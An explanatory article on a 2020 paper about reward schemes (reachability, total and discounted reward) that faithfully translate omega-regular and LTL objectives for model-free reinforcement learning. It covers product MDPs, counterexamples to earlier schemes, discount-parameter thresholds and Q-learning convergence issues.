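# Faithful and effective reward schemes for omega-regular objectives: the 2020 paper by Ashutosh Trivedi and colleagues

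## What problem does the 2020 paper address?

*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* is a 2020 paper by Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Sven Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Ashutosh Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak, of the universities of Twente, Colorado Boulder and Liverpool. They presented it at the 18th International Symposium on Automated Technology for Verification and Analysis (ATVA) in October 2020. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The paper addresses how to produce that reward when the designer's goal is a statement in logic about behaviour that never ends.

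Designers often write rewards by hand, and a learner maximises whatever they wrote, including any mistakes. Trivedi and colleagues regard the difficulty of translating a designer's intent into reward as a significant obstacle to the wider use of reinforcement learning. A logical formula can state the goal exactly, and a program can then turn the formula into a reward. The US National Science Foundation, whose grant supported the work, gave safety as the reason for pursuing this approach, since autonomous vehicles and robot swarms need methods that ensure correct behaviour.

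### Agents, strategies and discounting

Trivedi and colleagues model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has finite sets of states and actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Each transition has a label recording what is true at that moment, for instance that a robot has just entered a forbidden room. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions. A strategy, which most machine-learning papers call a policy, is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history and can randomise. A positional strategy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

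If the designer knows all the probabilities, graph algorithms can compute the best strategy for a logical goal directly. The 2020 paper addresses the case where the probabilities are unknown and the agent has to learn from experience. Model-free algorithms learn without building a model of the environment, which often lets them scale better than algorithms that build one. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state.

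These algorithms normally discount future rewards: a reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, whereas the sum would be infinite without discounting.

### From a formula to a product MDP

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for goals about endless behaviour. Its operator G ("globally") means that something holds now and at every later moment, and F ("finally") means that it holds now or at some later moment. The formula G¬b therefore requires the agent always to avoid b. The formula GF g requires that, at every moment, g holds then or later, so the agent has to visit g infinitely often. For example, if b is a stairwell and g is a charging point, the conjunction of the two formulas requires a cleaning robot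 to stay out of the stairwell and keep returning to the charging point.

The objective GF g requires g to hold infinitely often, so no finite stretch of behaviour can show whether it is met. If g means that a robot is charging, a robot that has charged a thousand times may never charge again, and one that has not charged yet may start and then keep returning to charge. This makes the objective hard to translate into rewards, because a learner only ever sees finite stretches of behaviour.

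A Büchi automaton is a finite-state monitor for such goals. It reads the labels of a run one at a time and moves between states. Some of its transitions are accepting, and it accepts a run if it takes some accepting transition infinitely often. Two states, "safe" and "trap", are enough for the cleaning robot. From "safe", a label with g but not b takes an accepting transition back to "safe", a label with neither takes a non-accepting transition back to "safe", and any label with b leads to "trap", which the automaton never leaves. Büchi automata recognise exactly the omega-regular objectives, which include everything that LTL can express.

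Trivedi and colleagues run the monitoring automaton alongside the agent's MDP. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* is the situation in the world and *q* is the state of the automaton, which records progress on the objective. In the product, the objective is to take accepting transitions infinitely often, and a strategy's satisfaction probability is the probability that its run does so. A strategy that is positional in the product may need memory in the original MDP, and *q* supplies that memory.

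### Choices without foresight

The two-state automaton is deterministic, so it has at most one move for each label from any given state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise some omega-regular objectives, such as FG g, "from some point on, g always holds". A Büchi automaton for FG g must choose when to enter a part where it can move only if g holds. In the product MDP, the learner also makes this choice, so each action there pairs an ordinary action with the automaton's next state.

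A nondeterministic automaton accepts a sequence of labels if *some* series of choices leads to acceptance, but the right choices may depend on labels that have not arrived yet. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an automaton over the letters *a* and *b* that has to guess each next letter before reading it. It accepts every infinite sequence, since for every sequence there is a series of correct guesses. But if a fair coin produces the letters, the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0. The product MDP therefore gives a satisfaction probability of 0 when the true value is 1, and a learner working on the product would wrongly treat the task as impossible.

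In any MDP, the highest probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often in the product is at most the highest probability of producing a run that satisfies the objective. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if the two are equal in every MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the same property as a game against nature, in which the automaton's choices must never stop the player from maximising the probability of an accepting run.

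The jump for FG g passes this test. The learner can wait until it reaches a region where it can keep g true and then jump, using only what it has already seen. More generally, limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make no further choices once they have taken an accepting transition, are good for MDPs under mild side conditions, and they still recognise every omega-regular objective. The 2020 paper's restriction to automata that are good for MDPs therefore loses no expressive power.

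### Faithful and effective

Applying model-free learning to omega-regular objectives involves three tasks, which Trivedi and his colleagues insist on keeping separate: finding a suitable automaton, turning its acceptance condition into a reward, and using an algorithm such as Q-learning to compute a strategy that maximises the reward. The same six authors had dealt with the automaton in their good-for-MDPs paper. The 2020 paper covers the reward and how it interacts with an off-the-shelf learner that applies its own discount.

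The title gives two requirements for a reward scheme. The scheme is *faithful* if a strategy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the omega-regular objective. It is *effective* if mainstream algorithms reliably and quickly learn such strategies from it.

Faithfulness is a mathematical property that one can prove or refute without running a learner. The paper's definition constrains only the strategies that maximize the reward, so a learner that stops short of the maximum has no guarantee. The NSF grant abstract describes faithfulness more broadly, as greater reward meaning a higher probability of satisfying the objective, which would rank all strategies correctly. Effectiveness is less precisely defined. Hahn and colleagues look for rewards that come often (dense rewards), vary little from run to run, and can be used by existing software with little extra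 work.

Reward machines are related devices, also finite-state monitors that read observations and emit rewards. According to Trivedi and colleagues, reward machines interpret specifications of finite behaviour and let the designer attach any numerical reward to any event, whereas in their own work the formal objective alone determines when the agent receives a reward.

### Why one point per accepting transition fails

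The simple reward (SR), which gives +1 for every accepting transition and no other reward, is not faithful. It is an obvious candidate because it is dense and trivial to implement, and the objective requires accepting transitions.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a four-state model that reappears in the 2020 paper as riskReward. The agent's only decision that matters is between a risky strategy and a safe one. The risky strategy has a 0.9 chance (in the 2020 version) of entering a region where every step is an accepting transition; otherwise it fails permanently. The safe strategy is certain to get accepting transitions, but only at every other step. The safe strategy is the right choice because it satisfies the objective with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for the risky one.

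To see what SR makes of this, take an idealised version in which both strategies start earning at once. The risky strategy collects 1/(1−γ) with probability 0.9. The safe one collects 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which is 1/(1−γ²). The comparison is

0.9/(1−γ) against 1/(1−γ²).

At γ = 0.99 the two sides are 90 and about 50.3, and the worse strategy wins easily.

Raising γ strengthens the preference for the risky strategy, even though the objective concerns the infinite future and a higher γ gives later rewards more weight. The left side divided by the right is 0.9 × (1+γ), which grows with γ and approaches 1.8. In this version the safe strategy wins only if γ is below about 0.11, because the learner then gives little weight to rewards after the first. A reward of 10 points instead of 1 doesn't change the preference, because both sides grow tenfold.

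As γ approaches 1, SR ranks strategies by their average number of accepting transitions per step, here 0.9 against 0.5, whereas the objective requires only that there be infinitely many. SR can therefore rank a gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of success above a safe strategy. If the safe strategy earned a reward only at every hundredth step, a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of success would beat it once γ was close enough to 1. Hahn and colleagues make the same point in the 2018 paper with a strategy that is guaranteed an accepting transition every ten steps. For the objective, this is better than a strategy with an even chance of taking one at every step or none at all.

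### Earlier rewards and their counterexamples

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) made the first attempt to learn such objectives through rewards, in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They used deterministic Rabin automata, which need no guessing but have a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has several pairs of sets, each made up of a good set and a bad set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function, positive on the good set and negative on the bad one, optimised each function separately, and then checked which of the resulting strategies met the objective. According to their theorem, if some strategy satisfies the objective with probability 1, then for at least one pair, maximising the reward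 finds such a strategy when γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

The theorem is false, and the 2018 paper, which appeared at the TACAS conference in 2019, contains two counterexamples. One uses two Rabin pairs. An agent starts in the corner of a two-by-two grid and must eventually stay for ever in one of two cells, marked g₀ and g₁, without ever entering the cell marked b. The action "go" takes it to its neighbour in the same row with probability *p* and to its neighbour in the same column otherwise, and the action "rest" keeps it where it is. The starting cell's neighbours are g₀ and g₁, so going once and then resting succeeds with certainty. But each reward function rewards only one of these cells. An agent that maximises the reward for g₀ and lands on g₁ keeps moving to try to reach g₀, and so risks entering b. The best satisfaction probabilities under the two rewards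 are 1/(2−*p*) and 1/(1+*p*). With *p* = 1/2, both are 2/3.

The other counterexample is riskReward. Its objective is a plain Büchi condition, equivalent to a single Rabin pair with an empty bad set, so the penalty never applies, whatever its size, and the 2014 reward reduces to SR. This is a stronger counterexample than the grid because it shows that a poorly chosen reward can fail even with a Büchi automaton, which doesn't require committing to one Rabin pair in advance. The six authors later showed in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that any attempt to use Rabin automata directly for model-free learning, without extra memory, must fail.

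Later work therefore moved to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, but used different reward schemes. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) kept a fixed positive reward and a constant discount factor. Its automata can have several accepting sets, and the agent earns nothing for returning to one set until it has visited all the others. With a single accepting set, this scheme amounts to SR.

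Hasanbeig and colleagues knew of the objection and answered it in an appendix, using a variant in which the safe action earns a reward at every third step. Their own algebra shows that for γ < 1 the safe action has the higher expected return only if γ²/(1+γ+γ²) exceeds the risky action's chance of success. The left side never reaches 1/3, so a risky action that succeeds nine times in ten has the higher expected return for every such γ. They respond that their algorithm learns in episodes of bounded length, which permits γ = 1, and argue that the safe action then earns more in the limit. This argument fails because they count the same number *n* of rewards for both actions, although the safe action needs three times as many steps to collect them. Over an episode of *N* steps, the safe action earns about *N*/3 and the risky one earns 0.9*N* on average.

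Hahn and colleagues judge the constant-discount approach not technically correct, but say it usually gives good results in practice. This is plausible, since SR goes wrong only when the strategy that earns reward most often differs from the one most likely to succeed, and in many tasks they are the same. A designer who does not know the MDP cannot tell in advance whether they are. Hahn and colleagues therefore kept SR in their experiments for comparison, alongside three faithful schemes.

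## How do the three faithful schemes turn the objective into reward?

The three faithful schemes, reachability reward (RR), total reward (TR) and discounted reward (DR), remove SR's bias towards frequent accepting transitions with a single parameter ζ between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition multiplies the agent's expected future reward by ζ. Other transitions carry no such penalty, so the number of steps between accepting transitions no longer matters.

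Hahn and colleagues introduced RR in 2018. Hahn, Perez and colleagues presented the newer schemes, TR and DR, in a short note in January 2020, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*. The ATVA paper added a full proof that TR and DR are equivalent.

### Reachability reward

RR adds a target state *t* to the product MDP, where the run stops. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, the run goes to *t* with probability 1−ζ and otherwise continues as before. Suppose an accepting transition originally led to one state with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.7. With ζ = 0.9, it now leads to them with probabilities 0.27 and 0.63, and to *t* with probability 0.1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching *t* and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is its probability of reaching *t*, written p(ζ).

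A program can do this without knowing the MDP's transition probabilities. It tracks the automaton's state, tosses a biased coin at each accepting transition, and ends the episode with a reward if the coin comes up "stop". Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call this kind of change a step-wise sampling-based reduction in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The program also doesn't have to find the regions of the product where the agent can keep taking accepting transitions forever. Standard verification algorithms begin with that search, which requires the MDP's transition graph, and a model-free learner doesn't have it.

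Now let *N* be the number of accepting transitions that a run would take if nothing ever stopped it. The run avoids *t* only if the coin comes up "continue" all *N* times, which has probability ζ^*N*. If *N* is infinite, this probability is 0 and the run is certain to reach *t*. Averaging over runs gives

p(ζ) = E[1 − ζ^*N*].

This formula does not include time. In the idealised version of riskReward, the safe strategy therefore has an RR value of 1 and the risky one has 0.9 for every ζ, even though the risky one reaches accepting transitions twice as fast.

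### Why RR is faithful

The formula also shows how RR can reward a run that fails the objective. A run that would take only a few accepting transitions may reach *t* on one of them and earn the reward. The proof bounds this error.

Under a positional strategy there is nothing left to choose, and the product MDP becomes a finite Markov chain. After a finite expected number of steps, such a chain settles in a set of states that it never leaves and in which it takes every available transition infinitely often. If one of those transitions is accepting, the run satisfies the objective. If none is, the run takes no further accepting transitions. Let *a* be the strategy's satisfaction probability and *f* the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles. Hahn and colleagues prove that

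a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1−ζ)f.

The left inequality holds because every satisfying run reaches *t* with probability 1. The right one holds because a failing run can reach *t* only from its accepting transitions, all of which come before it settles. If there are *k* of them, each leads to *t* with probability 1−ζ, so the run reaches *t* with probability at most k(1−ζ). Averaged over all runs, the rewards from failing runs add at most (1−ζ)f.

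A finite MDP has finitely many positional strategies, and at least one of them is optimal. Let *a\** be the best satisfaction probability, and let δ be the gap between *a\** and the best positional strategy that falls short of it. (If no strategy falls short, there is nothing to prove.) Let f_max be the largest value of *f* over all positional strategies and starting states. Now choose ζ so close to 1 that (1−ζ)·f_max < δ. For any suboptimal positional strategy,

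p(ζ) ≤ a + (1−ζ)·f_max < a + δ ≤ a\*,

and an optimal strategy has an RR value of at least a\*. The suboptimal strategy therefore can't maximise RR. This is the faithfulness theorem: there is a threshold ζ₀ such that, for every ζ from ζ₀ up to but not including 1, a strategy that maximises RR also maximises the satisfaction probability.

The same inequalities also imply that a positional strategy whose RR value is within ε of the best has a satisfaction probability of at least a\* − ε − (1−ζ)·f_max. Slightly imperfect learning, or a ζ slightly below the threshold, therefore lowers the satisfaction probability only a little as long as f_max is small compared with 1/(1−ζ).

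If some strategy satisfies the objective with probability 1, every ζ works, at least in theory. That strategy has an RR value of 1. Any strategy that can fail has some chance of taking only a finite number *k* of accepting transitions, in which case it misses *t* with probability ζ^*k* > 0. Its RR value is therefore below 1, however small ζ is.

### A strategy that looks good for twenty transitions

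Suppose a strategy takes 20 accepting transitions and then enters a region that has none. It never satisfies the objective, but its RR value is 1 − ζ^20, which is 0.878 at ζ = 0.9, 0.182 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999.

Suppose also that a rival strategy reaches, with probability 0.5, a region where accepting transitions continue forever, and otherwise takes none. Its RR value is 0.5 for every ζ. At ζ = 0.9, an agent that maximises RR picks the strategy that is certain to fail. The ranking becomes correct once ζ^20 exceeds 1/2, that is, above ζ ≈ 0.966. The general bound, with f_max = 20 and δ = 0.5, requires ζ > 0.975. It is slightly stricter than necessary because it adds up 20 separate chances of stopping, although a run can stop only once.

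If the rival strategy is instead certain to succeed, its value is 1 and RR ranks the two strategies correctly at every ζ. But at ζ = 0.5 the tempting strategy's value is less than a millionth below 1, so a learner that estimates both values from experience is very unlikely to tell them apart.

Hahn and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 on a model called "deferred". The agent's only decision is between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a region without any. The second has none until its final region, where they continue forever. Choosing the first chain satisfies the objective with probability 0 and choosing the second satisfies it with probability 1, so the theorem allows any ζ. The experiment used Q-learning with 20,000 episodes of length 80, and averaged five runs for each value of ζ.

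At low ζ, the learned values of the two chains were so close that the authors' software, Mungojerrie, treated them as tied and chose between them at random, which gave a strategy that satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. Once ζ was high enough to separate the two estimates, the satisfaction probability rose to 1. The estimated value of the failing chain kept falling as ζ increased further, and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999. Even when any ζ works in theory, a learner with limited experience and finite numerical precision may need a high one.

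Mungojerrie randomises between tied actions, which is useful because always choosing the same one can fail the objective. For example, a single state might have two actions that both lead straight back to it, one through an accepting transition and one through an ordinary transition. Both actions have an RR value of 1, since an agent that takes the ordinary one can still take the accepting one later. But an agent that takes the ordinary one every time never satisfies the objective. Choosing at random between the two takes the accepting transition infinitely often with probability 1. The faithfulness theorem applies to whole strategies, so an agent that derives its strategy from a table of action values has to handle such ties carefully.

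### Total reward

A high ζ makes RR's ranking correct but delays its reward. Under a strategy that never fails, the run takes an average of 1/(1−ζ) accepting transitions before it stops, which is 100 at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. The agent receives no reward until the last of these transitions.

TR keeps the modified MDP, including its target and coin, and changes only the reward. Every accepting transition gives a reward of +1, whether or not it ends the run. The agent's return is the number of accepting transitions it takes before stopping.

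TR resembles SR, but its random ending changes which strategy scores higher in the idealised riskReward. The risky strategy scores higher under SR, whereas under TR with ζ = 0.99 it is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the safe one is worth 100. The safe strategy collects reward half as fast, but its run lasts twice as long on average because only accepting transitions can end it.

Hahn and colleagues derive TR's faithfulness from RR's by counting visits to *t* in two ways. A run visits *t* at most once, so the expected number of visits equals the probability of reaching *t*, which is p(ζ). But the only way to reach *t* is through an accepting transition, and each accepting transition leads there with probability 1−ζ. The expected number of visits is therefore also 1−ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions, which is the expected total reward:

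p(ζ) = (1−ζ) · E[TR].

For a fixed ζ, TR is thus RR multiplied by the constant 1/(1−ζ), so the two schemes rank all strategies identically. TR therefore has the same threshold ζ₀ and the same guarantee for objectives that some strategy can meet with probability 1. At ζ = 0.9, the strategy with 20 accepting transitions has an expected total reward of 8.78 and the strategy with an even chance of meeting the objective has 5, so TR, like RR, ranks the wrong one higher.

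The wording of the theorem in the ATVA paper gives the probability of reaching *t* as r/(1−ζ), where *r* is the expected total reward, but the formula displayed beneath it correctly gives r(1−ζ). At ζ = 0.99 a perfect strategy has *r* = 100, so dividing by 0.01 would give a "probability" of 10,000. The January note has the same slip, but the proofs in both documents use the correct formula.

### Discounted reward

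DR removes the target and the coin, and works on the original product MDP. Runs never stop. The first accepting transition pays 1, the second pays ζ, the third ζ², and so on, so a run with *N* accepting transitions earns

1 + ζ + … + ζ^(*N*−1) = (1 − ζ^*N*)/(1−ζ),

and a run with infinitely many earns 1/(1−ζ). Ordinary discounting reduces a reward according to the number of steps before it. DR reduces it according to the number of rewards before it, or as Hahn and colleagues put it, "discount whenever you have earned a reward".

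DR and TR have the same expected value for every positional strategy. Under TR, the agent collects its (*n*+1)th reward only if its run has survived the first *n* accepting transitions, and the probability of surviving them is ζ^*n*. Under DR, the agent always survives but receives ζ^*n* instead of 1. The two effects cancel exactly. With P(*N* > *n*) for the probability that a run in the original product takes more than *n* accepting transitions,

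E[DR] = Σ ζ^*n* · P(*N* > *n*) = E[TR],

where the sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2, … . DR is therefore faithful above the same threshold as RR and TR.

DR and TR give the same average reward, but the rewards in individual runs can differ. At ζ = 0.99, the strategy with 20 accepting transitions earns 18.2 in every run under DR. Under TR, it earns a whole number from 1 to 20, depending on when the coin stops the run, with a mean of 18.2.

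Giving a reward of ζ^*n* directly would be awkward in practice because the reward would depend on how many accepting transitions came before, which the state of the product MDP does not record. Hahn and colleagues suggest giving a reward of +1 for each accepting transition and multiplying the discount on those transitions by ζ instead. If V is the expected future reward, an accepting transition to state *s′* has value 1 + ζ·V(*s′*), and any other transition to *s′* has value V(*s′*). Both versions give the same expected reward from the initial state and the same optimal strategies.

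The link between stopping and discounting extends beyond Büchi objectives. Alur and colleagues prove that any discounted problem whose discount factor varies from state to state is equivalent to one with a single discount factor in which the run also stops at random, with a probability that depends on the state. Their paper also helps explain why the schemes need to alter either the run or the discount. Even for the simple objective of reaching a goal once, they construct an MDP in which no reward function with a fixed discount factor is faithful for all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. If a policy is certain to reach the goal but takes long enough, discounting makes its reward lower than that of a policy that might reach the goal quickly but could also fail.

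DR is similar to an earlier scheme by Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses two linked discount factors, while DR needs only ζ. In 2023, Voloshin and colleagues used the same weighting as DR under the name "eventual discounting". *DeepLTL* (2024) describes eventual discounting as a discount based on the number of accepting visits so far.

### The threshold that the learner cannot compute

The theorems guarantee that a suitable ζ₀ exists, but they don't show how to find it. In the sufficient condition (1−ζ)·f_max < δ, both f_max and δ depend on the MDP's transition probabilities, which a model-free learner is meant to work without. Alur and colleagues call this the main drawback of RR and report that, in practice, users set ζ to a large default value. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) makes the same objection to this whole line of work, arguing that no fixed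 choice of the parameter can be certified in advance.

A small example shows that the problem is real. A machine produces an accepting transition at every step as long as it works, but at each step it breaks down for good with a tiny probability *q*. Since it is certain to break eventually, running it satisfies the objective with probability 0. Its RR value is nevertheless about (1−ζ)/(1−ζ+*q*). With ζ = 0.9999 and *q* = 0.00005, one breakdown in 20,000 steps on average, that is about 0.67, and RR prefers the machine to a rival that succeeds with probability 0.5. Raising ζ to 0.99999 lowers the machine's value to about 0.17 and corrects the ranking, but a machine that breaks down a hundred times less often would defeat that setting too. The states, the labels and the automaton are the same in every case. Only *q* differs, so inspecting the structure of the MDP can't reveal a safe ζ. (A designer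 might well be happy with a machine that runs for 20,000 steps, but the stated objective makes no allowance for that.)

The gap δ can also be extremely small. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, studied how close two positional strategies can be in their probabilities of reaching a goal. If the probabilities differ at all, their differences summed over all states come to at least

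(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest common denominator needed to write the transition probabilities of any one action as fractions. For 10 states, 2 actions and D = 10, this is about 10^−58. A ζ chosen to be safe against a gap of that size would be so close to 1 that ordinary double-precision arithmetic would round it to 1, and the agent would then never reach *t*.

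This is a worst-case figure, and typical problems are probably much easier. On nine standard benchmarks, the model-based algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues converged to optimal strategies by its second stage in the median case, long before its bounds on the values became tight. They think this suggests that the gaps that matter in practice are larger than the theoretical minimum.

A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, can sometimes choose ζ without knowing the threshold. Efficient graph algorithms can check, from the possible transitions alone, whether some strategy satisfies an omega-regular objective with probability 1. If such a strategy exists, every ζ is faithful, and the choice of ζ affects only how easily the agent learns. Otherwise, the designer has to use a large default value of ζ.

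Alur and colleagues left open whether any reduction from LTL to rewards could preserve optimal strategies without depending on the transition probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved that one exists for all omega-regular objectives if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. Their learning algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, so it doesn't rely on any single discount factor being high enough.

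## What does each scheme ask of a learner that discounts?

The faithfulness theorems for RR, TR and DR assume an agent that adds up its rewards with no discount besides ζ. Q-learning also applies γ at every step and learns from noisy samples. The three schemes favour the same strategies in theory, but they place different demands on such a learner. All three need γ to be much closer to 1 than ζ is.

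### Late rewards, noisy rewards and variable discounts

If ζ = 0.99 and every transition in a run is accepting, the agent under RR receives a single reward of 1, after 100 transitions on average. With 80-step episodes, 45 per cent end without a reward, even though the agent has acted optimally. At ζ = 0.9999, 99 per cent do. A learner whose estimates start at 0 learns nothing until it receives its first reward.

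TR gives reward from the first transition, but the total varies widely. Its mean is 1/(1−ζ) = 100 and its standard deviation is √ζ/(1−ζ), about 99.5. Roughly one run in ten has a total of 10 or less, and one in ten has a total of 230 or more. An agent that averaged complete runs would need about 9,900 runs to reduce its standard error to 1. Q-learning updates after every step, but it is subject to the same noise. Once it values the next state at 100, 99 accepting transitions in 100 give an update target of 101, and the other gives a target of 1.

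DR returns exactly 100 every time and gives reward from the first transition. It is harder to implement because the software must multiply future reward by an extra ζ after accepting transitions but not after others. Hahn and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. In the abstract, they describe their scheme with a single discount parameter as compatible with off-the-shelf algorithms. In the introduction, they say that DR requires implementations to accommodate "state-dependent discounts", whereas TR is straightforward to integrate. The introduction is more accurate. The change takes about one line of code in a Q-learner that stores its estimates in a table, but a library that accepts only a single number for γ needs modification. A designer who can't modify the library can use TR instead.

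### The scheme with two discount factors

In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues had already proposed dense rewards with a variable discount. Their agent earns 1−γ_B in each accepting state and nothing elsewhere. It discounts later reward by γ_B after an accepting state and by γ after any other. Both factors approach 1, but γ must do so faster, so that (1−γ)/(1−γ_B) tends to 0.

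The reason for this condition is easiest to see in a run that always returns to an accepting state after *n* other states. Its value is

(1−γ_B)/(1−γ_B·γ^*n*) ≈ 1/(1 + *n*(1−γ)/(1−γ_B)),

and it should be close to 1, because the run satisfies the objective. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments, which gives a value of 0.99 for *n* = 10. With γ = 0.99 as well, the value would be below 0.10, and certain success would look like a one-in-ten chance.

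Hahn and colleagues read this scheme as DR inside an ordinary discounting learner. The learner multiplies future reward by γ at every step, and DR adds a factor of ζ at accepting transitions, so γ_B = ζγ. In their account, ζ makes the reward faithful, and γ only makes each update shrink the errors in the learner's estimates (contraction). They also think γ should depend on γ_B, not the reverse, so a designer would first choose ζ for the task and then a γ high enough for that ζ.

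This explanation is simpler and makes clear which parameter does what. Bozkurt and colleagues introduced the scheme first, however, and their proof covers both discounts together. They show that each strategy's value tends to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, and that above some threshold below 1, the strategy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The faithfulness theorem for DR covers only the case γ = 1, so Hahn and colleagues need a further result to apply it to a discounting learner. Bozkurt and colleagues also warned that RR without discounting can mislead Q-learning. For instance, if all the estimates start at 1, no update can lower them.

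### Why γ must be much closer to 1 than ζ

In the idealised riskReward, where the risky strategy succeeds with probability 0.9 and the safe one needs two steps per accepting transition, the values under DR with a discounting learner are

0.9/(1−ζγ) for the risky strategy and 1/(1−ζγ²) for the safe one.

With ζ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99, the wrong strategy has a value of 45.2 and the right one 33.7, so the learner prefers the wrong one. Raising γ to 0.99999 changes the values to 89.9 and 99.8, and the learner prefers the right strategy. The preference switches near γ = 0.9987.

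The learner's discount brings back some of SR's preference for frequent accepting transitions, because it also shrinks future reward on the steps between them. How much this matters depends on 1−γ relative to 1−ζ. Suppose the safe strategy takes an accepting transition at every *k*th step and the risky one succeeds with probability *p*. When both parameters are near 1 and *pk* exceeds 1, the safe strategy wins roughly if

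(1−γ)/(1−ζ) < (1−p)/(pk−1).

For riskReward, the right-hand side is 1/8. If the safe strategy took an accepting transition only every 200 steps, even γ = 0.99999 would be too low at ζ = 0.99, because the safe strategy would have a value of 83.5 and the risky one 89.9.

Raising ζ without raising γ can therefore make a correct ranking wrong. With γ = 0.99, the safe strategy scores higher than the other at ζ = 0.9 (8.5 versus 8.3) but lower at ζ = 0.99. At ζ = 1, DR is the same as SR. A designer who raises ζ to ensure faithfulness therefore has to raise γ as well.

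RR and TR have the same problem. TR gives the same two values as DR, and RR gives those values multiplied by 1−ζ, so their order changes at the same γ under all three schemes.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that most algorithms for discounted reward become less stable as γ approaches 1. When γ is very high, neural networks and other approximators may also be too coarse to separate the best action from the next best. At γ = 0.99999, delaying a future worth 100 by one step reduces its value by only 0.001.

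### What goes wrong at γ = 1

Setting γ to exactly 1 would remove the bias, but it can stop Q-learning from working. After the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in *s′*, the algorithm updates its estimate Q(*s*, *a*) by setting

Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1−α)·Q(*s*, *a*) + α·(*r* + γ·max Q(*s′*, *a′*)),

where the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves. For DR, ζγ replaces γ on accepting transitions. Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if γ is below 1, the agent keeps trying every action, and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

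Hahn and colleagues show with a two-state example how this can fail at γ = 1. They set α = ζ = 1/2 and start all estimates at 0. In state 0, action *b* returns to state 0 and earns nothing. Action *a* is accepting and leads with equal probability back to state 0 or to a dead end, state 1. Under RR, a coin flip redirects half of these moves to the target *t*, which leaves a probability of 1/4 each for states 0 and 1. The true value V of state 0 then satisfies V = 1/2 + V/4, so V = 2/3. Under TR, V = 1 + V/4, so V = 4/3.

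Suppose the agent takes *a* in *n* episodes in a row and reaches *t* each time. Q(0, *a*) rises to 1 − 1/2^*n*. If *m* uses of *b* follow, Q(0, *b*) rises to (1 − 1/2^*m*)(1 − 1/2^*n*). Bad luck can later lower Q(0, *a*), but Q(0, *b*) never falls, because each update moves it towards the larger of the two estimates in state 0. With a fixed learning rate and continued exploration, lucky streaks of every length eventually occur, so Q(0, *b*) rises towards 1.

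Under TR, the estimates grow without bound. Q(0, *a*) grows by 1/2 each time *a* leads back to state 0 in an unbroken streak, so it reaches *n*/2 after a streak of *n*. Taking *b* then raises Q(0, *b*) to (1 − 1/2^*m*)·*n*/2. (Hahn and colleagues accidentally swap Q(0, *a*) and Q(0, *b*) here, and they call the dead end node 2, although their figure labels it 1.) Under DR, the same streaks can't push the estimates above 1/(1−ζ) = 2, because the update halves the future value on each accepting transition.

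No strategy in this example has any chance of satisfying the objective. An agent that keeps taking *a* eventually reaches the dead end, and *b* is not accepting. If state 0 were part of a larger MDP, an agent whose RR estimate had risen close to 1 would choose to go there over a region where it would have a 90% chance of success.

The underlying problem is that the equation for the optimal value has more than one solution. Under RR, the equation is V = max(V, 1/2 + V/4), which holds for every V ≥ 2/3. With γ below 1, the first term becomes γV and only one solution remains.

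Several later papers nevertheless set γ = 1 in the scheme with two discounts. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show that the Bellman equation can then have several solutions even for a fixed strategy. In their example, one action leads to an accepting state and another to a non-accepting state, and both states loop forever. The accepting state has value 1, but the equation for the non-accepting state is V = V, which any number solves. A value of 2 would make the wrong action look better. They prove that the solution becomes unique if the value is 0 throughout every region that the run can't leave and that contains no accepting state.

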